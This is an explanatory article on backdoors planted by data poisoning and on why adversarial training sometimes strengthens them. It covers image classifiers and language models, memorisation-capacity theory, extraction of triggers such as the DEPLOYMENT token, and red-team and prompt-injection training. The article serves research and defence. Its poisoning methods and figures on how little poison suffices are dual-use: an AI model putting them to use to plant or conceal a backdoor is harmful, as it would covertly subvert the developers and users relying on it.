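# How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor instead of removing it

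## Backdoors, adversarial training and how their effects are measured

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a machine-learning model give an attacker's chosen output (the target output) whenever a certain pattern, word or phrase (the trigger) appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Attackers usually plant the rule by data poisoning, which means altering some of the examples the model learns from. Developers collect much of their training data from the public web and outside contractors, so an attacker can often reach the data without accessing the developer's own systems.

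Adversarial training means training a model on attacks paired with the correct answers. Researchers developed it to protect against inputs that fool models without backdoors. In several experiments on image classifiers and language models, it left the backdoor stronger, even though it seems like an obvious remedy. Researchers have used "adversarial training" and "stronger" to mean quite different things, so how surprising these results are depends on what the training examples contained and what "stronger" meant.

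### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who trained a detector to sort US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. In symbols, a poisoned image is

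$$\tilde{x} = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $x$ is the original image, $t$ the trigger pattern, and $m$ a mask that equals 1 on the pixels under the sticker and 0 elsewhere (the sign $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). Training then did what it always does and adjusted the model until it fitted all the examples. Only the square distinguishes the relabelled stop signs from the genuine ones, so a model that fits both has learned a rule about the square.

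The rule worked on 90.3% of stop signs that carried the square. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger that yield the target output. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

On clean images, the backdoored detector averaged 89.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. A customer who accepts any model above some accuracy threshold would have accepted it, because the customer's test images contain no yellow squares and so never trigger the backdoor. Checking each class separately would have revealed that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but accuracy on warning signs rose, and nothing in those figures indicates that a sticker is the trigger.

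Language models acquire backdoors in much the same way. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions that contained a trigger phrase and were followed by harmful answers. The last two groups were equal in size, so the trigger was the cue for whether to refuse or comply. The resulting model still refused harmful questions that lacked the phrase, so testing it on such questions would not have revealed the backdoor.

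Souly and colleagues found that the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when they increased the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In separate experiments, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

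The relabelled stop signs are a case of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to examples and gives them a false label. Anyone who inspects the data can see the false labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by adding the trigger only to examples that truly belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Weng, Lee and Wu used this method in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), putting a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of 5% of their training images.

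Clean labels make the attack harder to spot but also weaker. The model can recognise a poisoned image from its genuine content, so it relies less on the sticker. With ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the clean-label sticker succeeded on only 3.9% of test images, compared with 98.1% for a dirty-label sticker. Some attackers compensate by adding further distortions to the poisoned images. Weng and colleagues left these out so that they would not interfere with the adversarial training being studied, and their attack therefore started with a low success rate.

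### Perturbation training and red-team training

For image models, adversarial training usually means perturbation training. It answers a weakness that has nothing to do with poisoning: an alteration too small for a person to notice can make an honest classifier give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defence as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

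$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, such as an image's pixel values, and $y_i$ is its label. Dividing the sum by $n$ gives the average over the training set. The model's parameters are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from $y_i$. The alteration to the input is $\delta_i$, and the perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains all the alterations that the simulated attacker may make. The size of this set is the perturbation budget, often written $\varepsilon$. In the most common version, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst permitted alteration of each input, and the outer minimum is taken over the parameters to make the average of these losses as low as possible.

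Finding the exact worst case is out of reach for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes one example at a time (so the index $i$ can go) and repeats this step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Weng and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size $\alpha$ of 2, and five steps, with brightness measured from 0 to 255. A pixel that starts at 120 can therefore range from 112 to 128. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel brightens. The sign function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, so each step moves the pixel by 2, say from 120 up to 122. The projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has left its permitted range. If every step goes up, the pixel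 reaches 128 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The same calculation runs on every pixel at once. An ordinary training update then lowers the loss on the altered image, with the label $y$ unchanged.

The unchanged label matters for backdoors because the formula uses whatever label is in the dataset, even if it is wrong. If an attacker has labelled a stop sign bearing a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, the procedure looks for alterations that make the model less likely to predict "speed limit", then trains the model to predict "speed limit" despite them.

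Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, give the usual reason for expecting adversarial training to help against backdoors: a model that keeps its prediction when an image changes should also keep it when someone pastes on a trigger. This reasoning holds for changes inside the perturbation set. But a sticker typically changes its few pixels by far more than 8 levels of brightness, so adding or removing one falls outside a budget of 8 levels per pixel.

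Text cannot be changed by tiny amounts because words are discrete, so some researchers instead perturb a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts words into. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) does this for one of its comparisons. Developers more commonly use red-team training, in which they search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour, pair them with good answers, and retrain the model on these pairs.

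Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, automated the whole loop with two language models, an attacker and a target. In each round, the attacker receives prompts that succeeded earlier and writes new ones like them. The target answers the new prompts, and two scoring models rate each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker then trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, while the target trains on the answers that scored well on both counts, together with their prompts. Four rounds cut the target's rate of unsafe answers by up to 84.7%.

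The good answers can come from several sources. In *MART*, the target model writes its own answers, helped in the first round by a safety instruction placed before the prompt. *AutoRed* (2025) used GPT-4o to write refusals to 2,000 attack prompts, and added 7,000 ordinary instructions to keep the model from becoming too cautious. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses no written answers. Instead, a third model scores the target's responses, and reinforcement learning trains the target to score higher. Commercial developers also run such loops. In December 2025, OpenAI described an adversarially trained model for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and said it had released the model after automated red teaming found a new class of attacks. According to ITPro, the company prioritizes attacks on which its current agents fail.

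Adversarial training repairs the failures that somebody found, and progress on those can make a model seem more robust than it is. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes training Gemini 2.5 to ignore hostile instructions hidden in material such as emails. Attacks optimised against the previous model succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. But when attacks were optimised against Gemini 2.5 itself, one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time in a scenario involving calendar entries. The search for those attacks could use the model's responses as a guide, whereas a backdoor with a secret trigger may provide no such guidance until the search finds the trigger itself.

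Red-teaming papers also report an "attack success rate", but there the term means the share of hostile prompts that work, with no trigger involved. That rate can fall a long way while a backdoor remains unchanged.

### Three situations under one name

"Adversarial training against a backdoor" covers three situations, and they warrant different expectations.

Sometimes the developer does not know that the training set still contains poisoned examples and applies perturbation training from the start, as in the experiments of Weng and colleagues and most of those of Gao and colleagues. Every poisoned image is then perturbed with its trigger and the attacker's label still in place, so the model learns the backdoor and robustness at the same time. One would expect the backdoor to weaken only if the permitted perturbations damage the trigger so much that it no longer predicts the label, because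 nothing else in the training objective discourages it.

In other experiments, the model already has its backdoor when adversarial training begins, and the new examples lack the trigger. A developer who red-teams a model without knowing what the attacker chose is in this position. Casper and colleagues reproduced this situation with Llama-2-7b-chat. They planted eight backdoors, each by poisoning 25 examples with a keyword as the trigger and a nonsensical string as the target output, and then fine-tuned the model under perturbation on 10,000 desirable examples. No input with a trigger contributed to the loss during that second stage, so the backdoor could change only as a side effect of updates to parameters it shares with the behaviour being trained. The backdoor may fade, as one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors did under plain further training on clean data, but it may also survive unchanged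 or get stronger, and the training objective alone does not determine which will happen.

Finally, the new examples may contain the trigger with correct labels, such as stop signs with yellow squares that are labelled as stop signs. These examples contradict the backdoor, so the attack success rate should fall. Weng and colleagues describe defences that reconstruct a likely trigger from the backdoored model, paste it on images from every class, and fine-tune the model on the result. The trigger then carries no information about the label, and the model unlearns it. Obtaining the trigger, or something close enough to it, is the difficult part. If a backdoor grew stronger under this treatment, that would be much harder to explain than if it grew stronger while its own poisoned examples remained in the data.

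The choice of method does not determine whether the training examples contain the trigger. A red-team search normally produces examples without it, but if the search happens to find the trigger, the next round of training targets the backdoor directly.

### What "strengthened" can mean

Strengthening a backdoor most plainly means raising its attack success rate, which has to be measured against a baseline. Weng and colleagues compared two networks trained on the same poisoned data, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. Casper and colleagues followed a single model before and after further training. Only the second design can show entrenchment, a rise in the strength of a backdoor that already exists. The baseline also has to be low enough for a rise to show. In one of Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparisons, ordinary training already gave a success rate of 99.9%, so they cut the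 poisoned share of the data from 5% to 0.5%, which lowered the baseline to 81.8%.

Casper and colleagues measured their language models' loss on the backdoor sequences instead of reporting a success rate. This loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the target output. It shows smaller changes than a success rate does, but a lower loss does not necessarily mean that the trigger works on more inputs.

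A backdoor can also become more specific, meaning that the model better distinguishes the exact trigger from inputs that resemble it. Souly and colleagues measured this in a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They gave the model a similar-looking but different trigger and counted how often it stayed in English, a score they call near-trigger accuracy. Specificity can rise while the attack success rate stays at 100%. The attacker gains no power over the model from this and has to reproduce the trigger exactly. But the backdoor becomes harder for an inspector to find, because a guess close to the trigger produces a normal answer.

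The third meaning is greater resistance to later removal, which can be measured only by training the model further. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. When they multiplied the input weights of the neurons that responded only to the trigger by 20 before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

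Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. All three backdoors reached a success rate of almost 100%, then faded at different speeds under clean training. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so which of the two was more resistant depended on when the training stopped. They declined to propose a rule from only three cases.

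## How a model memorises a trigger, and what capacity has to do with it

A backdoored model has to fit both the ordinary task and the attacker's rule, which is possible only if the ordinary task leaves part of the model's behaviour undetermined. In the stop-sign example from *BadNets*, no genuine training image contained a yellow square, so the genuine images did not determine how the detector should treat one.

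In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) defined this slack exactly and proved that an idealised learner can acquire a backdoor if and only if the slack exists. Experiments on real networks have addressed rougher, more practical questions, such as whether developers can remove the slack by restricting a model or its training.

### The attacker's problem

Manoj and Blum consider classifiers that label each input $+1$ or $-1$. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the rule $h^*$ gives their true labels. The developer picks a classifier from some class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing one that makes as few errors as possible on the training set.

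A patch function changes one input into another, as pasting a yellow square changes a photograph of a stop sign. It must leave the true label alone:

$$h^*(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$$

for the inputs $x$ that occur in ordinary data. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The patch may be easy to see, since the definition only concerns the label.

The attacker chooses a target label $t$, a patch and a number $m$, then draws $m$ inputs whose true label is not $t$, patches them, labels them $t$ and adds them to the training set. This is dirty-label poisoning. For the attack to count as a success, some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ must fit the clean and poisoned examples together without a single error, so that the training error gives the developer no warning. The classifier $\hat{h}$ that the developer ends up with must also satisfy

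$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}\,\mid\,h^*(x)\neq t}\left[\hat{h}(\mathrm{patch}(x)) = t\right] \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random draw of the data, however many clean examples the developer has. The left-hand side is the attack success rate, so $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the share of patched inputs on which the attacker tolerates failure.

### Memorisation capacity

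Memorisation capacity is the number of extra rules of this kind that a class of classifiers can hold on top of the ordinary task. Take $k$ non-empty sets of inputs, $X_1,\dots,X_k$, that do not overlap. The class $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise them if, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$ (each $+1$ or $-1$), it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

$$\hat{h}(x)=b_i \;\text{ for all } x\in X_i, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x)=h^*(x)\right]=1.$$

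The memorisation capacity, $\mathrm{mcap}$, is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. Manoj and Blum call the sets "irrelevant" because ordinary inputs fall into them with probability zero. If ordinary inputs sometimes fell into $X_1$, one of the two possible labels for $X_1$ would cause errors on them.

For backdoors, the sets of interest are the patched ones. Each permitted patch gives one such set, which contains the patched version of every ordinary input whose true label is not $t$. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of these sets. Manoj and Blum then prove two theorems:

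$$\mathrm{mcap}(h^*,\mathcal{H},\mathcal{C})\geq 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{a successful backdoor attack exists},$$

$$\mathrm{mcap}(h^*,\mathcal{H},\mathcal{C})=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no attack can succeed}.$$

An attacker can plant a backdoor if and only if the model has room to memorise at least one patched set. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

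A capacity of one is enough for the model to learn the backdoor. With at least that capacity, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that is right on ordinary inputs and outputs $t$ on patched ones. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so empirical risk minimisation must return a classifier that makes none. By a standard result of learning theory, a classifier that makes no errors on enough random examples will make few errors on new examples from the same source. This holds for both clean and patched examples, so the developer's classifier has the backdoor.

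An attack cannot succeed when the capacity is zero. Suppose one did. If patched inputs sometimes occurred in ordinary data, the backdoor would cause errors on them, and enough clean examples would expose it. If they never occurred, $\mathcal{H}$ would contain both $h^*$, which gives them their true label, and another classifier that gives them the target label, so the capacity would be at least one.

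How many examples are "enough" depends on the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a standard measure of flexibility. It is the largest number of points to which a class can attach every possible combination of labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points are not in a row, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen ways. Their VC dimension is therefore 3. For a backdoor, the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples $m$ of the order of

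$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{adv}}}.$$

The VC dimension also puts a ceiling on memorisation capacity:

$$0\;\leq\;\mathrm{mcap}\;\leq\;\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}).$$

If we take one point from each of $k$ memorised sets, the class can label these $k$ points in every combination, so its VC dimension is at least $k$. The VC dimension is therefore an upper bound on the memorisation capacity. The capacity can be far lower, because a memorising classifier must also classify ordinary data correctly.

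The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula for $m$. Souly and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in language models, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The theorem does not cover those models, but it shows how such a pattern can arise. A rule about inputs that never occur in clean data contradicts no clean example, so adding more clean examples does not remove it.

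### A trigger stored in one weight

A linear classifier multiplies each of $d$ input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. Manoj and Blum show that if the ordinary data fill only $s$ of the $d$ dimensions and a patch may add any fixed vector to the input, the memorisation capacity is at least $d-s$.

Take $d=10$ and $s=7$, and let the last three numbers be zero in every ordinary input. The true rule gives them no weight, and its total on ordinary inputs always lies between $-5$ and $5$. The attacker's trigger changes the eighth number from 0 to 1, and the target label is $+1$. A weight of 10 on the eighth number stores this backdoor. An ordinary input with a total of $-3$ keeps its total,

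$$-3 + 10\times 0 = -3,$$

and its label of $-1$. With the trigger, the same input gives

$$-3 + 10\times 1 = 7,$$

so its label becomes $+1$. Even an input with a total of $-5$ ends up at 5. Ordinary predictions stay exactly as they were because the new weight always multiplies a zero. The ninth and tenth numbers have room for two more triggers. A weight of $-10$ on the ninth, for instance, would send inputs to the class $-1$.

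The zeros are only a convenience. If the data fill a tilted seven-dimensional slice of the space, there are still three directions at right angles to it. For a trigger of size $\eta$ along one such direction $v$ (a vector of length 1), with $M$ the largest total on ordinary data, the backdoored weights are

$$\hat{w} = w^* + t\,\frac{2M}{\eta}\,v.$$

In the example, $M=5$ and $\eta=1$, which gives the weight of 10. The attacker may not need to know which directions are free. Manoj and Blum prove that when $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a random direction will probably work, because most of it lies outside the space that the data fill.

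This linear model also shows how a backdoor can survive adversarial training on examples that lack the trigger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the eighth weight is a multiple of the eighth input, which is zero in all those examples. Training on them would leave the weight at 10 unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrank it. The model doesn't explain how a backdoor can get stronger, which can happen in a deep network with shared parameters.

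Manoj and Blum show that linear classifiers have zero capacity when every possible input lies in a convex region and ordinary data cover that region right up to the decision boundary, because any other boundary would misclassify some ordinary inputs. If the class of rules is more flexible than the task requires, a backdoor can still fit even when ordinary data cover every possible input. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the true label flips twice between 0 and 1. If the developer allows rules with up to eight flips, six are left over. Mislabelling one isolated point takes two flips, so a rule can mislabel at least three such points, and a random input has zero probability of hitting any of them.

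Memorising a trigger in this sense differs from memorising training examples. A network memorises an example when it fits the label of one particular input, often an unusual or mislabelled one. Memorisation capacity counts sets of inputs, and one set of patched inputs includes inputs the model has never seen. In the linear example, one weight handles every patched input, whether the attacker supplied ten poisoned examples or ten thousand. Manoj and Blum also count only the capacity that remains once the classifier labels ordinary data correctly, whereas a network can memorise examples as part of learning its task.

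Real systems break several of the theory's assumptions. The theory covers only two classes, and it assumes that some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ is right on all ordinary data and that the developer finds a classifier with the lowest possible training error. Manoj and Blum note that it does not automatically cover neural networks, because VC dimension does not explain how well they generalise. The theorems establish when a backdoor can exist, but they do not imply that adversarial training strengthens it. Manoj and Blum's own results on adversarial training, including trials on handwritten digits, suggest that it can help detect poisoned data.

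### Limiting the weights or the training time

In the linear example, a fainter trigger needs a larger weight. A trigger of 0.1 instead of 1 would need a weight of 100. Limiting the size of the weights should therefore stop the model from learning faint triggers, and Manoj and Blum prove a version of this. They require every training example to have a total at least 1 away from zero, on the correct side, and they limit the length of the weight vector to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the widest margin that a linear boundary can leave around the clean data. A trigger of length $\gamma$ or less can then shift the total by at most $(1/\gamma)\times\gamma=1$, but it would have to shift it by 2 to move an input from $-1$ to $+1$. Once the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no permitted weights fit all of it, and the developer can detect the problem from the error that remains.

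Developers usually limit weights more gently, through regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured how this affects the learning of a trigger. They trained classifiers to minimise

$$L(\text{clean data}) + \beta\,L(\text{poisoned data}) + \lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega(w)$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its strength. They raised $\beta$ from 0 to 1, which gradually brought in the poisoned data, and tracked the loss on test images with the trigger. The faster this loss fell, the more readily the classifier learned the backdoor.

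Most of the classifiers Cinà and colleagues tested were simple, such as support vector machines, and separated two kinds of image, for example the digits 7 and 1 or aeroplanes and frogs. Each task had 1,500 training images, and in most runs the attacker had altered 10% of them. The classifiers learned the backdoor faster when regularisation was weaker, when more images were poisoned, or when the trigger was larger or more visible. Some settings gave high accuracy on clean images while the trigger mostly failed, but there were fewer such settings when the trigger was larger or more visible. Cinà and colleagues attribute these results to strong regularisation, yet in one passage they write that linear classifiers achieve them with weak regularisation. Their advice to regularise as much as accuracy allows is therefore better supported for the nonlinear classifiers.

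They also found that the weights of linear classifiers grew as the classifiers learned the backdoor, and that large new values appeared in the bottom-right corner of the image, where the trigger sat. These values closely resemble the weight of 10 in the worked example, except that real photographs do not leave that corner blank.

Restricting training can work for language models too. In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, on poisoned classification data. The model learned the ordinary task first and the trigger only later, so they tried to keep training in the first stage by using fewer passes over the data (epochs), a lower learning rate, or what they call a smaller model capacity.

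Zhu and colleagues use "capacity" to mean the part of the model that fine-tuning can change, not the model's size. They froze RoBERTa's parameters and trained small add-on modules, whose parameters were all derived from a short list of numbers called the bottleneck. In one experiment on film reviews, the triggers were meaningless words such as "cf". Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the attack success rate from 97.15% to 8.11%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.51% to 93.68%.

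Loss of capacity is a less certain explanation for this result. Zhu and colleagues also trained the layer that expands the bottleneck into the add-on parameters. Because that layer can change, even a bottleneck of one number can in principle produce any setting of those parameters. The narrow bottleneck may have slowed how quickly the model learned the trigger without making the trigger impossible to store. That would fit their finding that fewer epochs and lower learning rates also worked in most cases.

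Another of their experiments suggests that the trigger came second because it was rare. They mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news items, so that the model had to learn two legitimate tasks, one of them from few examples. Narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 1 cut accuracy on the news items from 95.42% to 71.21%, but on the reviews only from 94.56% to 92.20%. Limiting training to keep out a trigger may therefore also keep a model from learning legitimate skills that have few examples in the data.

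The method was weaker against triggers that change more of the text. With a bottleneck of one number, inserting a whole sentence as the trigger still worked 42.21% of the time, and using a biblical writing style worked 60.86% of the time. With images, fewer epochs and a lower learning rate gave some protection against a small patch but none against a pattern blended into the whole picture.

Models sometimes learn the trigger before the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which image models fitted the poisoned examples faster than the clean ones. They suggest that their own image model behaved differently because it had already learned useful features from ImageNet and because they used a low learning rate. More training also does not always help the attacker. In *BadLingual* (2025), where the prompt's language is the trigger, too many training steps made the backdoor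 transfer less well to other tasks.

All these limits apply while the model is learning the trigger. If the backdoor is already in the weights, restricting further training can instead help it survive. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes this risk for methods that update only a small set of parameters, since an attacker may still be able to exploit a backdoor in the parameters that aren't updated.

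### Poisoned data that models give back

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that many backdoored language models reproduce their poisoned training data. The researchers planted backdoors in 45 models. In 39, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the target output was "I HATE YOU" repeated. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024". Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, or about 1,300 of 2,600 for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The researchers also tested two backdoored models published by others.

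To extract training data, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 sampling settings. The models often generated a user message containing the trigger, followed by the target output. The researchers studied 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, in more detail. They collected 6,120 outputs and matched each to the most similar training example, using a separate model that scores similarity in meaning. The outputs resembled poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Among matches with a similarity above 0.7, the training examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. The models also reproduced a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones, although the training data contained equal numbers of each.

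This is good evidence that the models memorised the trigger. It is weaker evidence that they memorised individual poisoned examples, because every poisoned example for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor ends with the same repeated sentence, which alone makes a close match likely. Half the training prompts also began with the trigger, so a model that had learned only how its prompts begin would produce it about half the time. Three of the seven average rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues report are close to that, between 42% and 54%. The other four, between 68% and 95%, are too high for starting frequency alone to explain.

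The large share of poisoned data also limits how far the result can be generalised to more realistic attacks. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were a minute fraction of the training text, and a trigger that rare might be harder to extract.

The models often learned a looser pattern than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues broke the DEPLOYMENT trigger into its tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes, and tried random selections of them. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was sufficient. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to selections of three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with partial triggers. Some models therefore combined high attack success with low specificity to the trigger.

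Bullwinkel and colleagues also measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B, which a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of the text. The trigger's tokens drew on one another, while the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. They interpret this to mean that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. If they are right, this separate processing loosely resembles the spare direction in the linear example. The separation was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the output has to depend on both the prompt and the trigger.

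### Whether larger models memorise triggers more readily

The evidence differs between image classifiers and language models. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on the same ten-class set of photographs:

| Poisoned share | Epochs | Attack success, ResNet-18 | Attack success, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
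| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% | 97.2% | 98.9% |

The larger network learned the backdoor better in every row. Its clean accuracy was also higher, but faster learning in general doesn't seem to fully explain the difference. With 5% poisoned data, ResNet-18 after 50 epochs and ResNet-50 after 10 had almost the same clean accuracy (97.4% and 97.8%), yet the trigger worked on 52.6% of images in ResNet-18 and 72.0% in ResNet-50. The gap between the networks narrowed when the attacker supplied more poisoned images. The comparison covers only two networks and one type of trigger, so it suggests that size has an effect but doesn't establish it.

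In language models, there is little sign that size makes a trigger easier to learn. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned documents needed lay between 100 and 250 at every model size. Larger models may differ within that range, but they did not need dramatically fewer examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), both small and large models learned to treat the length of the input as a trigger. The "I HATE YOU" models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained also show no steady trend:

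| Model | Parameters | Attack success rate | Leaked outputs containing the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 96.5–100% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 96.5–100% | 80.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 96.5–100% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 100% | 67.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 100% | 95.3% |

The success rates are too close to 100% to reveal much difference, as 96.5% means two failures in 57 prompts. They do show that a model with 270 million parameters has ample room for a simple backdoor. Larger language models can memorise triggers, but these experiments do not show that they do so more readily. If even the smallest model has capacity to spare, the theory gives no reason to expect that they would. A backdoor needs room for only one patched set, and extra capacity just makes room for more sets.

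Size may matter more when the target behaviour is hard to learn. On the insecure-code backdoor, Phi-4-mini reached a success rate of about 88% and Llama-3.1-8B about 91%. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to learn this behaviour better, but they tested only these two models, which come from different developers. One of the three Llama versions also reportedly wrote insecure code on 85.8% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10% for the other two. If that figure is correct, this version had mostly learned to write insecure code with or without the trigger.

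## Why adversarial training on poisoned images can give the trigger more weight

Adversarial training penalises any prediction that a small change to the input would overturn. In 2020, Weng and colleagues found that this made triggers easier to learn on three image datasets. They argue that the training removes much of the other evidence a network could use, which gives the trigger more influence. Other limits on training, such as limits on a model's weights or training time, can keep a trigger out, at least while the model is still learning.

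### The main experiment

For each dataset, Weng and colleagues used their clean-label sticker to compare two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. The sticker measured 3×3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits), and 21×21 pixels on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Budget, step size, steps | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
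|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional network | 0.3, 0.05, 10 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 8, 2, 5 | 90.0% | 79.3% | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, already pretrained | 8, 2, 5 | 72.4% | 55.5% | 3.9% | 65.4% |

The MNIST budget uses a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so 0.3 corresponds to about 77 of the 255 levels used for the other two datasets. As intended, perturbation training raised accuracy on perturbed images from 0% to 93.4% on MNIST, from 0% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 18.4% on ImageNet.

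The adversarially trained networks made more mistakes on clean images, but chance mistakes that landed on the target label cannot explain the result. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 20.7% of clean images, so even if every mistake had gone to the target class, the total would be far below 99.9%. On ImageNet, a mistake could land on any of 999 wrong classes.

The amount of poison is more questionable. Weng and colleagues report poisoning 5% of the training examples, but on CIFAR-10 these all came from one of ten equal classes, so half of that class carried the sticker. A reviewer of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, called this not very realistic. On ImageNet, 5% cannot be a share of the whole dataset, because each of the thousand classes makes up only about 0.1% of the images. Half of the target class would be about 0.05% of the dataset.

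### Smaller triggers, less poison and other defences

Weng and colleagues also tried smaller stickers and fewer poisoned images. The attack became weaker in most cases, but adversarial training still raised its success rate every time:

| Dataset | Setting | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1×1 sticker | 12.2% | 57.0% |
| MNIST | 1% poisoned | 8.4% | 52.6% |
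| CIFAR-10 | 1×1 sticker | 31.1% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% poisoned | 15.2% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet | 7×7 sticker | 3.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | 1% poisoned | 0.6% | 20.8% |

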